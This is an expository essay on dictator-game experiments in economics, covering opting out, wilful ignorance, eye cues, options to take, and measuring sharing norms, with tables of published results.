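Participants in these experiments learned that they could opt out only after planning a gift. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, in *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences* (2012), let people decide beforehand whether to play a dictator game at all. Many people who would have shared if they had to play chose to stay out, some of them though it meant giving up money. When the experimenters offered more money for playing, they mostly attracted people who shared little. An ordinary dictator game doesn't offer this choice, so its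 results combine the gifts of people who are happy to share with those of people who would have avoided the game if they could.

### Choosing not to know

Leaving the game keeps the recipient from learning about it. In another well-known experiment, dictators could avoid learning how their own choice affected the recipient. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, first offered dictators a plain choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for the recipient, and $5 for each. According to She and Sanfey (2023), in *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*, 74% chose the equal split.

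Other dictators saw only their own payoffs, $6 or $5. The recipient's payoffs were either the same as before or the other way round, so that taking $6 would leave the recipient with $5. Dictators could click a button to find out which, for free. Only 56% clicked it, and dictators in this version were significantly less generous.

A dictator who prefers $5 each to a 6/1 split has every reason to click to see the recipient's payoffs. If they are reversed, she can take $6 and leave the recipient with $5, which is better for her and no worse for the recipient than an equal split. If they aren't, she can choose the equal split. If she takes $6 without looking, she risks the 6/1 split she would have rejected. Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people are fair in the plain version mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, "either to themselves or others".

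Which motive matters depends on what the recipient can find out. If the recipient never learns whether the dictator looked at the recipient's payoff, a dictator who cares only about the recipient's opinion gains nothing by not looking. She could look, take the $6 anyway, and let the recipient assume she hadn't known. Staying ignorant helps only if she wants to avoid facing the choice herself. Refusing free information in private therefore suggests a concern for self-image, whereas paying to leave before the recipient hears about the game suggests a concern for social image.

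The self-signalling model describes how self-image could affect giving. She and Sanfey explain that a choice has outcome utility, which comes from its results, and diagnostic utility, which comes from what the person learns about herself by making it. A dictator who takes $6 knowing that the recipient will get $1 learns something unwelcome about herself. If she doesn't know what the recipient will get, taking the $6 is less clear evidence of what she is like.

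A weakness of this explanation is that not clicking the button is also an action, and she could easily work out her reason for it. The excuse works only if she judges her choice at face value and doesn't ask herself why she didn't click. People may well be capable of that, but this is an assumption of the model.

*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Linh Vu, Margarita Leib and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. When participants could avoid the information, 40% did, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone had it. Vu and Leib's Scientific American article, *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, reports that 55% of choices were altruistic when everyone had the information and 39% when participants could avoid it. It adds that the researchers could not tell which participant had made which choice, so fear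 of the experimenter's judgement is unlikely to explain the pattern.

Some people may skip the button because they are confused, lazy or indifferent. Vu and Leib argue that if these were the only reasons, people who clicked it would be no more generous than people who were given the information automatically. But those who clicked were seven percentage points more likely to make the altruistic choice.

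However, a completely selfish participant also has no use for the information, because she takes the $6 regardless. If people like her skip the button more often than others, those who click will be more generous on average, even if nobody is protecting a self-image.

The drop from 55% to 39% is more informative, because selfish participants make the same choice with or without the information. Of every 100 people, about 55 share when they know the consequences, and about 16 of those 55, or roughly three in ten, stop sharing when they can avoid knowing. Some of the 16 probably just didn't bother to click to find out, so three in ten is closer to an upper limit on the proportion of sharers who were looking for an excuse.

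This estimate assumes that nearly everyone who stayed ignorant took the larger payment, as the totals imply. About 60% of participants clicked, and 64% of them chose altruistically, which accounts for 38 of the 39 points. But the article also reports that only 60% of ignorant participants took the larger payment at their partner's expense. If that were right, generosity would have fallen by about one point rather than 16, so the figures can't all measure the same thing.

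She and Sanfey found no such effect in an online experiment with 114 people. Participants made 40 choices between an equal split with a charity and an unequal one, and hiding the charity's share did not change how often they were generous. They asked to see the share more often when the charity supported the cause they cared about most, which suggests that people look partly because they want to help.

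The stakes may have been too low for anyone to need an excuse. Each coin was worth 15 euro cents and only one of the 40 choices counted, so keeping ten coins instead of five earned a person about two cents more on average.

### Pictures of eyes

If concern for appearances is automatic, a picture of eyes might trigger it even without a real observer. Haley and Fessler reported that dictators gave more when their computer screen showed a pair of stylised eyes. Later field studies linked pictures of eyes to more honest payment, less theft and less littering.

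Evidence from economic games that artificial eyes make people more generous has proved weak. *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Northover and colleagues that found no significant effect of artificial eyes on generosity in dictator or public goods games. An earlier study by Lv and colleagues tested four kinds of economic game and found an effect only in the dictator game. Another recent meta-analysis found that results differ by setting and type of behaviour.

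In a 2025 experiment, Lv and colleagues asked people to spend a minute imagining a pair of eyes watching them, imagining a flower, or emptying their minds. In the standard dictator game, the three groups gave 43, 42 and 48 tokens out of 100, and the differences could easily be due to chance. This is a poor test of the original claim. Dictators could chat online with the recipient before deciding, which probably helps explain why they gave so much. Also, participants' bonuses depended only on a second game, so the tokens in this one seem to have been worth no money.

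In the second game, people decided 24 times whether to give up some money for a charity. Those who had imagined eyes agreed 14 times on average, compared with 10 after imagining a flower and 9 after emptying their minds. They also felt more watched, but this feeling did not explain their extra donations. Lv and colleagues suggest that the eyes reminded people of social norms. A simpler possibility is that telling people to imagine someone watching them, and then asking them to donate, made the experimenter's expectations obvious.

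Studies using pictures of eyes therefore add little to the evidence that people give in order to look fair to others. That evidence comes from experiments in which the dictator has a real audience or a chance to avoid one.

### Giving without an audience

One reply to the image account is that many people give when nobody can judge them. In the private game run by Dana and colleagues, 13 of the 24 dictators gave something, and none of these 13 took the $9. The average gift across all 24 was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the standard game run alongside it, but in groups this small the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

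Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, removed both the experimenter and the recipient as audiences. They compared an ordinary double-blind game with one in which recipients didn't know where the money came from or even that they were in an experiment. Andreoni and Bernheim cite the later published version as evidence that concern about what a recipient might think has only a small effect on giving when the recipient is sufficiently removed from the dictator. But the experimenter couldn't identify the dictators in either game, so most people who give mainly to impress someone may have stopped giving even in the ordinary one.

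Giving in private is strong evidence that social image doesn't explain everything, but it can't rule out self-image, because dictators always know what they chose. The best available test lets dictators avoid learning how their choice affects the recipient. About seven in ten of the people who share when informed still share when they can avoid this information. They could be sharing for the recipient's sake, or because choosing not to find out would itself feel selfish.

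Another reply is that wanting to look fair only makes sense if people value fairness. In Andreoni and Bernheim's model, an equal split impresses the audience because some dictators really are fair-minded. If none were, the audience would learn nothing about the giver from a gift of $5, and nobody would gain by pretending. This is a good answer to the claim that image concerns show everyone to be selfish at heart. But it implies only that some people are fair-minded, and any particular giver may still be pretending.

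Concern for image could distort the measure by raising transfers, or also by changing how dictators rank. In the model, when chance doesn't intervene, a more fair-minded dictator never gives less than a less fair-minded one. Transfers would then be too high but would still rank people correctly, apart from ties. This holds because everyone in the model cares about image in the same way, which real people almost certainly don't. Someone who would give $2 whether or not anyone knew would rank below someone who would give nothing in private but $5 when the recipient will hear about it.

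The exit experiments suggest that the size of a gift doesn't reveal which kind of person gave it. In both rounds of the standard game, dictators who had planned larger gifts were about as likely to take the $9 and leave as those who had planned smaller ones.

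## Why do fewer people give when they may also take?

What a dictator gives depends partly on options she may never use. In the standard game, the worst she can do to the recipient is give nothing. Nicholas Bardsley and John List each ran versions in which dictators could also take money that the recipient already had, and far fewer people gave. This makes a transfer harder to interpret as a measure of altruism. If a dictator gives $2 because she wants the recipient to have it, it isn't obvious why she would stop wanting that when the rules also let her take.

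### What an extra option should change

In List's game, both people get $5 and the dictator gets another $5, so she starts with $10 and the recipient with $5. The total stays at $15, so every possible outcome lies on the budget line *x* + *y* = 15, where *x* is the dictator's final amount and *y* is the recipient's. The rules determine how much of that line she can choose from.

| Transfer | Dictator ends with | Recipient ends with | Available when the dictator can |
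|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | $10 | only give, take $1, or take $5 |
| $2 | $8 | $7 | only give, take $1, or take $5 |
| $0 | $10 | $5 | only give, take $1, or take $5 |
| −$1 | $11 | $4 | take $1 or take $5 |
| −$5 | $15 | $0 | take $5 |

Suppose she gives $2 when she can only give, because she prefers 8/7 to 10/5. Now the rules also let her take a dollar, which would make the split 11/4. Economists usually assume preferences are convex, which means that a mixture of two outcomes is at least as good as the worse of the two. The 10/5 split is a mixture of 8/7 and 11/4 (one third of the first and two thirds of the second). If she liked 11/4 at least as much as 8/7, she would also have to like 10/5 at least as much as 8/7, and she doesn't. So she must like 11/4 less than 8/7. The same reasoning applies to every outcome in which she takes more, including 15/0, so she should still give $2.

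Adding the option to take should affect only dictators who gave nothing without it, since some of them may have wanted to take money all along. The average transfer can therefore fall, but the share of people who give should stay the same. Both the Fehr–Schmidt function and the CES function that Andreoni and Miller fitted to their students' choices predict this.

Without convexity, the prediction is weaker. A dictator might prefer giving $2 to giving nothing, and prefer taking $5 to either, so she gives when she can only give and takes when taking is allowed. But she still has no reason to switch from giving $2 to giving nothing, because both options are available in both games. More generally, someone who chooses an option from a large set should also choose it from any smaller set that contains it, a requirement the economist Amartya Sen called property α.

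### Bardsley's and List's results

Of the experiments in Bardsley's *Dictator game giving: altruism or artefact?* (2008), the one closest to List's let dictators give up to seven units of money or take up to two. In *Welfare-Based Altruism* (2018), Breitmoser and Vorjohann note that giving became less common in both Bardsley's and List's experiments when dictators could also take, though not every difference was statistically significant. They add that a sizeable group of dictators took as much as they could when taking was allowed.

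List recruited students at the University of Maryland in 2005 and used different people in each version of his game.

| The dictator could | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer | Recipient's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only give | 24 | 71% | $1.33 | $6.33 |
| also take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 | $5.33 |
| also take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 | $2.52 |
| also take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 | $4.00 |

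The share of dictators who gave fell by half when they could also take one dollar, and hardly any gave when they could take as much as they could give.

The version with the $1 option also bears on property α, Sen's weaker requirement. List's averages imply that about ten of the 46 dictators, roughly a fifth, took the dollar. But the share of givers was 36 percentage points lower than in the baseline. Even if everyone who took the dollar would otherwise have given, some other dictators must have given nothing when they would otherwise have given something, which no fixed ranking of final payoffs allows. However, the baseline had only 24 dictators, and the difference in the share who neither gave nor took could easily be due to chance. So List's data clearly contradict convex preferences but only suggest a violation of property α.

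In the last version, people in both rooms first spent half an hour sorting and handling mail for a charity's fundraising campaign. List told them that the dictators, in room A, had earned $10 for this work and the recipients, in room B, $5. Of the 47 dictators, 66% neither gave nor took, and only 13 took anything, significantly fewer than when the same options applied to windfall money. Recipients ended up with $1.48 more on average than in the windfall version, even though a slightly smaller share of dictators gave. The share of givers alone would therefore wrongly suggest that earning the money made people slightly more selfish.

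### Danish adults and the pooled data

One possible explanation is that dictators don't know whose money it is. The money is a windfall from the researcher, and a dictator who can only give may think the recipient has an equal claim to it. If she can also take the recipient's share, she may conclude that the whole sum is hers.

Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), in *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, tested this explanation online with Danish adults aged 21 to 84. The dictator started with 200 kroner and the recipient with 100, about $50 in all. Dictators could give up to 100 kroner, and in two of the four versions they could also take up to 100. In two versions, each person first earned 150 kroner by counting orange cells in a series of grids. The equal work and pay were meant to establish that both had equal claims to the money.

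| | Could only give | Could also take |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall money | 74% gave | 34% gave |
| Earned money | 71% gave | 36% gave |

The option to take had almost the same effect whether or not people had worked for the money, so Cappelen and colleagues reject uncertainty about who was entitled to it as the explanation. Their test has a gap, because the instructions provisionally gave the dictator 200 kroner and the recipient 100 even after each had earned 150. A dictator could have taken this as a sign that the researchers did not regard the two claims as equal.

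The different starting amounts may also explain why work mattered in List's experiment and not in this one. List's dictators could do nothing and everyone would keep exactly what they had earned, whereas the Danish dictators had to give 50 kroner for that to happen.

This study had 430 dictators, more than twice as many as List's, and it shows that the effect isn't limited to students. The fall was about as large among men as women, older people as younger, and people with more education as those with less.

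Engel's meta-analysis, by contrast, reported no significant effect of letting dictators take. In *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* (published online in 2013), Zhang and Ortmann recoded these games in his data and found a substantial and significant reduction in giving. Grech, Nax and Soos, in *Incentivization matters*, then checked his data against the original papers and found further errors. For example, Engel had often entered the standard deviation of people's choices instead of the standard error of the mean, which gave some experiments the wrong weight. After these corrections, the estimated reduction was 6.5 percentage points of the endowment and was no longer significant.

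This disagreement matters less than it might seem, because the variable that Grech and colleagues describe records only whether dictators could take. It does not distinguish an option to take one dollar from an option to take everything. The estimate also relies on comparisons between experiments that differ in many other ways. The experiments by List and by Cappelen and colleagues changed the range of transfers and kept the other instructions nearly identical, so they are much better evidence about this change.

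### Reading the options as a hint

Bardsley attributed the fall in giving to experimenter demand. On this view, dictators interpret the standard game as a request to give, and an option to take weakens that request. The purpose of the study becomes less clear, and keeping everything no longer looks like a refusal to participate.

People evidently respond to what the options mean as well as to where they lie on the list. If participants treated the list only as a scale, they would choose a similar position on it wherever it started and ended. List's averages for windfall money fit this well. On a scale from the most selfish transfer (0%) to the most generous (100%), the average dictator was at 27% when she could only give, 22% when she could take $1 and 25% when she could take $5. But when the money was earned, the average with the $5 option was 40%. In Denmark, the average for windfall money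 rose from 29% without the option to take to 39% with it.

A simpler version of the explanation, that people pick the middle option because it looks normal, fits List's results less well. When dictators could give or take up to $5, the middle option was to do nothing, but the median dictator with windfall money took $4.50.

Participants in the Danish experiment were at home with no experimenter present, and only the national statistics office could link their login codes to names. The share of givers still fell by 40 percentage points when taking was allowed, compared with 61 in List's experiment. This result counts mainly against explanations that depend on being watched, because a hint in the instructions works just as well on someone at home.

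Experiments with charities are harder to explain in this way. Livingston and Rasulmukhamedov (2023), in *On the interpretation of giving in dictator games when the recipient is a charity*, repeated List's comparison with anonymous partners and again found much less generosity when dictators could take. But when the recipient was a charity, people gave just as often whether or not they could take, and the most common choice was to give the charity everything. *Data and code for: Giving in Dictator Games When the Recipient is a Charity* (2025), from a German university, replicates these results.

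If people gave less simply because the option to take made them think the study wasn't about giving, they should have given less to charities too. The artefact explanation could still hold if a charity's name is itself a strong hint to give, but people also have reasons to give to a charity that have nothing to do with the experiment. The more natural reading is that changing the options has a large effect when people have little other reason to give, as with an anonymous student in the next room.

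### Comparing a gift with the worst alternative

Another explanation is that people judge how kind an act is by comparing it with the worst thing they could have done. In the standard game, giving nothing is the most selfish choice, so a dictator has to give something if she wants to think of herself as kind, or wants the recipient to. If she could have taken $5, giving nothing already spares the recipient a loss. List says the option to take gives dictators the "moral authority" to give nothing. He also points out that this option gives them many more ways to show they aren't entirely selfish. In the standard game, a gift is the only way to show this, so a researcher can't tell whether a dictator who gives cares about the recipient's income or just wants to avoid making the most selfish choice.

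Korenok, Millner and Razzolini showed in *Taking, giving, and impure altruism in dictator games* (2014) that a version of this idea fits within Andreoni's model of impure altruism. Suppose leaving money with the recipient produces the same warm glow as giving it. If a dictator with $10 can take the recipient's $5 but takes only $3, she has in effect given $2, because she could have had all $15. Millner explains in VCU News' *The dictator games* (2014) that if people see the choice this way, an option to take moves the whole range of outcomes in the dictator's favour, and the recipient should end up with less.

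Giving could disappear even if a dictator's motives stay the same. Suppose she always leaves the recipient exactly $2 more than the rules require. She gives $2 when she can only give, gives $1 when she can also take up to $1, and takes $3 when she can take up to $5. Under the last set of rules, a researcher would count her among the people who take.

If every dictator in List's baseline had left the recipient the same amount above the minimum under the other rules, the average transfer would have been $0.33 when dictators could take up to $1, which is what List found. When they could take up to $5, it would have been −$3.67, but the actual average was −$2.48. The Danish dictators departed much further from this pattern. They gave 29 kroner on average when they could only give, so they would have taken 71 on average when they could take up to 100, but they took only 21. Something that had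 not led people to give kept them from taking more.

### Taking may feel worse than giving feels good

Korenok and colleagues tested whether leaving money feels the same as giving it. They compared games that offered the same final payoffs but required different amounts of taking to reach them. For example, a dictator can end with $13 and the recipient with $2 if the dictator starts at 10/5 and takes $3, or starts at 15/0 and gives $2. If leaving money felt the same as giving it, the starting point would make no difference. But recipients tended to end up with more when the dictator had to take more to reach a given split. Korenok and colleagues conclude that the "cold prickle" of taking is stronger than the warm glow of giving, and agree with List that existing models of social preferences can't account for the data.

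List added outcomes that dictators could not reach before, while Korenok and colleagues kept the outcomes the same and changed whether dictators reached them by giving or by taking. Their result therefore need not contradict List's, even though taking goes with better outcomes for recipients in their experiment.

Later studies mostly support the finding of Korenok and colleagues. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) combined 7,262 decisions from 39 experiments and found that dictators left recipients about 35.5% of the money when they had to take it, compared with 27.5% when they had to give it. The difference was larger when people had earned their endowment or the recipient was a charity. Moffatt and Zevallos cite evidence that some dictators will pay to be in a giving game rather than a taking one. *Giving and taking in dictator games* (von Blanckenburg, Tebbe and Iseke, 2023) is an exception.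 It found that the average amount left was similar in both games for men and for women, although men were more likely to leave nothing when they were taking.

A dislike of taking, or "cold prickle", can explain why people take less than the warm-glow calculation predicts, but not why they stop giving. A dictator who hates to take can ignore the new option and give her $2 as before. So the cold prickle has to be combined with something that makes giving less attractive, such as a comparison with the worst alternative. It also wasn't strong enough to stop at least half of List's dictators from taking $4.50 or more of windfall money when they could.

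### Changing the reference point

Breitmoser and Vorjohann question the assumption of convexity instead. They suppose that a dictator cares about how the recipient will feel about the money, and that people feel gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as what they expected to get. Below that point, the first dollar lost hurts most and each further dollar hurts less. Such a dictator may give $2 if she can only give. If she can also take, she may think that losing $5 would hurt the recipient little more than losing $3, and take the full $5.

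S-shaped feelings about gains and losses would explain why some people give under one set of rules and take a lot under another. They fit less well with the version in which List's dictators could take only $1. The first dollar taken should hurt the recipient most relative to what the dictator gains, so most givers should have kept giving. Yet the share of dictators who gave fell by 36 percentage points in that version, more than half of the 61-point fall across List's experiments. S-shaped feelings can't explain the whole pattern unless the reference point also moves when the rules change.

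Breitmoser and Vorjohann have broader evidence than any single experiment provides, because they re-analysed about 6,500 decisions by 981 people in nine laboratory studies. They fitted each model to one set of games and used it to predict behaviour in others. This is a demanding test, since a model with extra parameters usually fits the data it was built on but often fails elsewhere. Adding reference points to a CES model of altruism consistently improved the predictions, while adding a warm glow and a cold prickle did not reliably improve them.

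*Rational Choice in Games with Externalities and Contractions* (Cox, Sadiraj and Tang, 2019) extends Sen's property α, a consistency requirement, to include moral reference points. In an approach like this, a person's choices must be consistent only as long as the reference point stays the same. If adding or removing an option moves the reference point, her choice can change too.

The reference-point explanation was developed for public goods games, in which people contribute different amounts depending on whether they have to pay into a common fund or refrain from taking out of it, even when the possible payoffs are the same. In dictator games, if the reference point depends on the least that the rules can leave the recipient, adding an option to take lowers that point, and dictators should give less. If it also depends on what each person starts with, dictators can behave differently in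 giving and taking games that have the same final payoffs.

A researcher could explain any result by choosing a suitable reference point after seeing it. Cox, Sadiraj and Tang (2022), in *Morally Monotonic Choice in Public Good Games*, address this problem by requiring reference points to be observable. If a researcher can work out the reference point from the rules alone, the theory makes testable predictions. List's explanation, that different sets of options invoke different social norms, has the same problem unless researchers measure the norms separately from the transfers.

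None of these explanations alone accounts for all the results. Comparison with the worst alternative is the best explanation for why giving falls so sharply after such a small change, and the dislike of taking best explains why dictators don't then take everything. A reference point that depends on both the options and the starting amounts could explain both results, but something more would be needed to explain why people keep giving to charities.

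### Most dictators don't take the maximum

List also stressed that many dictators avoided the most selfish choice under every set of rules. About 36 of 46 turned down a free dollar. When they could take up to $5 of windfall money, the median transfer was −$4.50, so at least half left the recipient 50 cents or more. When the money was earned, 34 of 47 took nothing.

List relates this to what he calls the moral cost of selfish behaviour. If taking any money bothers someone as much as losing $3 would, she won't take $1 but will take $5. This could explain why nearly twice as many people took $5 when allowed to as took $1 when that was the most they could take. List adds that giving nothing in the standard game seems to carry a different kind of moral cost, which his experiments don't explain.

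He also suspected that nearly everyone would take the full $5 if the experiment were completely anonymous and suitably worded. The Danish experiment partly tests this, since neither the recipient nor the researchers could identify the dictator. The median transfer of windfall money was zero, so at least half of the dictators took nothing. Anonymity alone therefore doesn't lead most people to take all they can. But the wording may have restrained them. In the instructions, the dictator's extra 100 kroner was "provisionally allocated", while each person's first 100 was simply allocated, which suggests that the recipient's money really belonged to the recipient.

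In these results, an option to take makes people look more selfish if a researcher counts givers, but less selfish if the researcher measures how much people give up for the recipient. Fewer Danish dictators gave when they could also take. But they gave up an average of 79 kroner, measured against the most they could have kept, compared with 29 kroner when they could only give. In List's games with windfall money, the same figure rose from $1.33 to $2.52 when dictators could take up to $5.

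We also can't tell from these experiments whether the option to take changes how individuals rank, because List, like Cappelen and colleagues, compared different groups of people. The people who give most in the standard game may also take least when taking is allowed, in which case transfers could still rank people by generosity under any one set of rules. Or the biggest givers and the smallest takers may be different people, the first with a strong urge to share a windfall and the second with a strong reluctance to take what isn't theirs.

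List's results for dictators who had earned their money give some reason to suspect that many were following a rule about who should keep the money. Of these 47 dictators, 31 neither gave nor took anything. If they had been weighing the recipient's welfare against their own, and cared about it to different degrees, their choices would probably have been spread along the range. A dictator who thinks everyone should keep what they earned will neither give nor take, however much she cares about the recipient.

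## Does giving reflect social norms about sharing?

Dictators may bring several rules about sharing into the laboratory, such as letting people keep what they earned and splitting a windfall. How much a dictator gives would then depend on which rule she thinks applies and how much she minds breaking it.

Economists often used norms to explain surprising results after the fact. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), set out to measure norms first and then predict behaviour from them. They define a social norm as a group's shared perception of how appropriate each possible action is. These norms concern what people ought to do, which may differ from what most people do. They apply to actions and not just outcomes, so taking $5 from someone and declining to give them $5 can break different norms even when both lead to the same split.

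In the account of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, every culture has shared scripts for who should get what in different circumstances, and people judge whether a division is fair by applying the script that seems to fit.

Krupka and Weber write a dictator's utility from an action *a* as

*U*(*a*) = *V*(*x*) + *γ* × *N*(*a*)

Here *x* is the money the dictator ends up with and *V*(*x*) is what that money is worth to her. *N*(*a*) is how appropriate people think action *a* is, from −1 for very inappropriate to 1 for very appropriate. The weight *γ* is how much she cares about acting appropriately. If *γ* is zero, she keeps everything.

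### Paying people to match each other's ratings

To measure *N*, Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people who never played the game themselves. The procedure had three steps:

1. Each person read a description of a dictator game that listed every possible action and what both players would end up with.
2. She rated each action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. There was no neutral answer, because people might have chosen it just to match each other.
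3. The experimenters picked one action at random and paid $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it was the most common one in the session.

Someone who privately sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money does best by reporting what she expects others to say. The payment therefore rewards people for knowing the shared view, whether or not they agree with it.

About half of the raters read about the standard $10 game. The others read about a "bully" game, in which both players start with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both games allow the same final splits. The table shows the average ratings for some of these splits, with the four answers scored as −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1.

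| Final split | Standard game | Rating | Bully game | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10/$0 | give $0 | −0.80 | take $5 | −0.90 |
| $9/$1 | give $1 | −0.64 | take $4 | −0.83 |
| $8/$2 | give $2 | −0.44 | take $3 | −0.67 |
| $7/$3 | give $3 | −0.16 | take $2 | −0.38 |
| $6/$4 | give $4 | 0.14 | take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5/$5 | give $5 | 0.87 | do nothing | 0.93 |
| $0/$10 | give $10 | 0.18 | give $5 | 0.04 |

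People in both groups considered the equal split the most appropriate choice and keeping everything the least appropriate. But they judged taking more harshly than failing to give, especially when the dictator took only part of the recipient's money.

### How the same person can give different amounts

Suppose a dictator values each dollar she keeps at 1 and has a *γ* of 2.83. In the standard game, keeping everything gives her a utility of 10 − 2.83 × 0.80 = 7.74 and splitting equally gives her 5 + 2.83 × 0.87 = 7.46, so she keeps everything. In the bully game, keeping everything gives her 7.45 and the equal split gives her 7.63, so she leaves the recipient's $5 alone. No other split gives her more in either game. She cares about money and norms equally in both games, but the recipient gets nothing in the standard game and $5 in the bully game.

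Krupka and Weber then had other students make these choices for real money. The students stayed behind after lectures at Carnegie Mellon University, and each dictator moved bills between two envelopes alone in the hallway.

| | Standard game | Bully game |
|---|---|---|
| Dictators | 52 | 54 |
| Recipient got nothing | 31% | 30% |
| Recipient got $1 to $4 | 46% | 28% |
| Equal split | 15% | 33% |
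| Recipient's average amount | $2.46 | $3.11 |

As the ratings had predicted, the bully game produced more equal splits, and among dictators who left the recipient less than $5, more left nothing.

From these choices, Krupka and Weber estimated that students would give up $5.66 to take an action rated 1 instead of one rated −1. That is $2.83 for each point on the scale, the value of *γ* in the example. The model correctly predicts that equal splits become more common, but it underestimates the increase. Their estimates imply a rise from about 19% of choices to 27%, less than half the actual rise.

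Like the Fehr–Schmidt model, this model has trouble explaining gifts of $3. If we use the average ratings and value each dollar equally, a dictator's best choice is to keep everything or split equally, whatever her *γ*. Krupka and Weber fit the gifts in between by allowing for random variation in people's choices.

Dictators may also differ in what they think the norm is. About 30% of the raters considered a $3 gift at least somewhat appropriate. Suppose a dictator agrees with them, and thinks giving $0 or $1 is very inappropriate, $2 somewhat inappropriate, $4 somewhat appropriate and $5 very appropriate. With the same *γ* of 2.83, she gets 7.94 from giving $3, 7.83 from an equal split and 7.17 from keeping everything. She gives $3, while someone with the same *γ* who goes by the average ratings gives nothing. A transfer therefore reflects both what a dictator believes the norm is and how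 much she cares about following it.

### Ratings for exits and options to take

Krupka and Weber also had people rate the choices in several earlier experiments, including one by Lazear and colleagues in which dictators could avoid the game and still collect $10. Raters gave avoiding the game an average of −0.07, compared with −0.82 for playing and keeping the $10. The recipient gets nothing either way, but raters thought it was much worse to keep everything after agreeing to play.

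In List's game, giving nothing was rated −0.75 on average when dictators could only give, and −0.26 when they could also take a dollar. These ratings independently support List's idea that the option to take makes giving nothing more acceptable.

Krupka and Weber used the weights from their own experiment to correctly predict the main changes in both of these experiments. However, they predicted too much fairness in List's games, where dictators had $5 to share instead of $10. When they estimated the weights from List's data, the amount people would give up to move from −1 to 1 was only $2.67. They expect much higher stakes to require different weights too, so a *γ* estimated in a $10 game isn't a fixed trait that applies to every amount.

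### Do the ratings measure a norm?

Krupka and Weber argue against the possibility that raters just report what they would do themselves or what they think others would do. If raters did this, nearly all of them would have to expect equal splits, but equal splits are much less common than that. In the standard game, 83% of raters called the equal split very appropriate, but only 15% of dictators chose it.

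People who have just kept the money might also bend their ratings to excuse themselves. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in a paper also called *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, tested this with 114 students at Maastricht University. Thirty-eight rated the actions as outsiders. The others first played the game with €10, then tried to match the ratings of someone who had played the same role.

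| | Outsiders | Dictators | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | −0.81 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| Split equally | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The groups did not differ significantly on any action, although with 38 people in each group, the study could detect only fairly large differences. Erkut and colleagues contrast this with a study by Rustichini and Villeval, who asked people for their personal opinions about fairness before and after they played. Participants who had acted against their first opinion tended to change it to fit what they had done. Paying people to match others probably helps because a dictator who makes excuses risks losing the bonus.

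Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the comparison between giving and taking with 751 Americans and again found that people rated taking as less appropriate. But about half of those who used Krupka and Weber's method misunderstood the task at first. The instructions ask raters for their own judgment, but they earn a bonus for guessing the most common answer.

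Huffman and colleagues also asked some people to rate the actions with no bonus for matching others' ratings. These ratings showed the largest gap between giving and taking, and they best predicted the choices of Krupka and Weber's dictators. But Huffman and colleagues cite work by Aycinena and colleagues, who found that the matching method predicted best in other versions of the dictator game. Ratings without a bonus may also be less reliable on controversial questions, where people could give the answer that sounds best.

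The difference in ratings has been easier to reproduce than the difference in behaviour. Capraro and colleagues list four studies that did not find that dictators left recipients more when the choice involved taking, although on average across many experiments they do. So people may agree that an action is worse without doing it less often.

### Following a rule when nobody benefits

Ratings measure what a group thinks is appropriate, but they don't show how much any one person cares about following the norm. In *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016), Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov designed a task to measure this. Participants guided a figure across a computer screen past a series of red traffic lights. The instructions said to wait for green, but waiting cost participants money. Crossing on red carried no penalty, and waiting benefited nobody else.

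People who waited longer also tended to give more as dictators. The waiting task had no recipient, so concern for a recipient can't explain why they waited. This suggests that some dictators give more than others partly because they are more willing to follow rules in general.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov think people bring these rules with them from ordinary life. But the experimenter set the traffic-light rule, so the task may also measure obedience to the experimenter. If obedient people wait at the lights and also treat a dictator game as a request to give, the correlation supports the experimenter-demand explanation as much as the norm explanation. Someone who cares little about small sums would also wait longer and give more.

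### When the dictator has earned the money

If dictators share because they think people ought to split a windfall, they should share much less when they have earned the money. Cherry and colleagues had dictators earn their endowment by taking a 17-question exam that paid $10 or $40 depending on their score. These dictators were more selfish than those in earlier studies. When their choices were also completely anonymous, 92% of those with $10 and 97% of those with $40 gave nothing, and nobody gave more than 20%. In a similar double-blind game with unearned money, about 40% of dictators had shared.

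Engel's meta-analysis also found that dictators give less when they have earned the money. But a dictator who keeps her earnings could be following a rule about earned money or could just be more reluctant to part with money she worked for. Letting the recipient earn the money instead helps tell these explanations apart.

In *Yours, Mine, and Ours*, Oxoby and Spraggon (2004) varied where the dictator's money came from, using 168 pairs of students. In one version the dictator earned it by taking a 20-question exam, and in another the recipient did. Up to eight correct answers earned $10, nine to fourteen earned $20, and fifteen or more earned $40. In a third version, the dictator got one of these amounts at random.

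Every dictator who had earned the money gave nothing. The table shows what happened in the other two versions.

| Money to divide | Random amount: gave nothing | Recipient earned it: gave nothing | Recipient earned it: gave more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 35% | 38% | 13% |
| $20 | 26% | 3% | 31% |
| $40 | 11% | 0% | 63% |

When the amount was random, nobody gave more than half. When the recipient had earned $40, dictators most often gave back three quarters of it. Recipients who had earned $10 received no more than those in the random version, perhaps because a student could get $10 without trying.

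Oxoby and Spraggon think dictators gave these large gifts because they respected the claim that recipients had gained by working for the money. They also see the gifts as reciprocity, since recipients who worked hard were trusting a stranger not to keep everything. Their experiment can't separate the two motives, because a recipient who earned more had also shown more trust. Reluctance to part with hard-earned money can't explain the gifts, because the dictators had not earned the money in either version.

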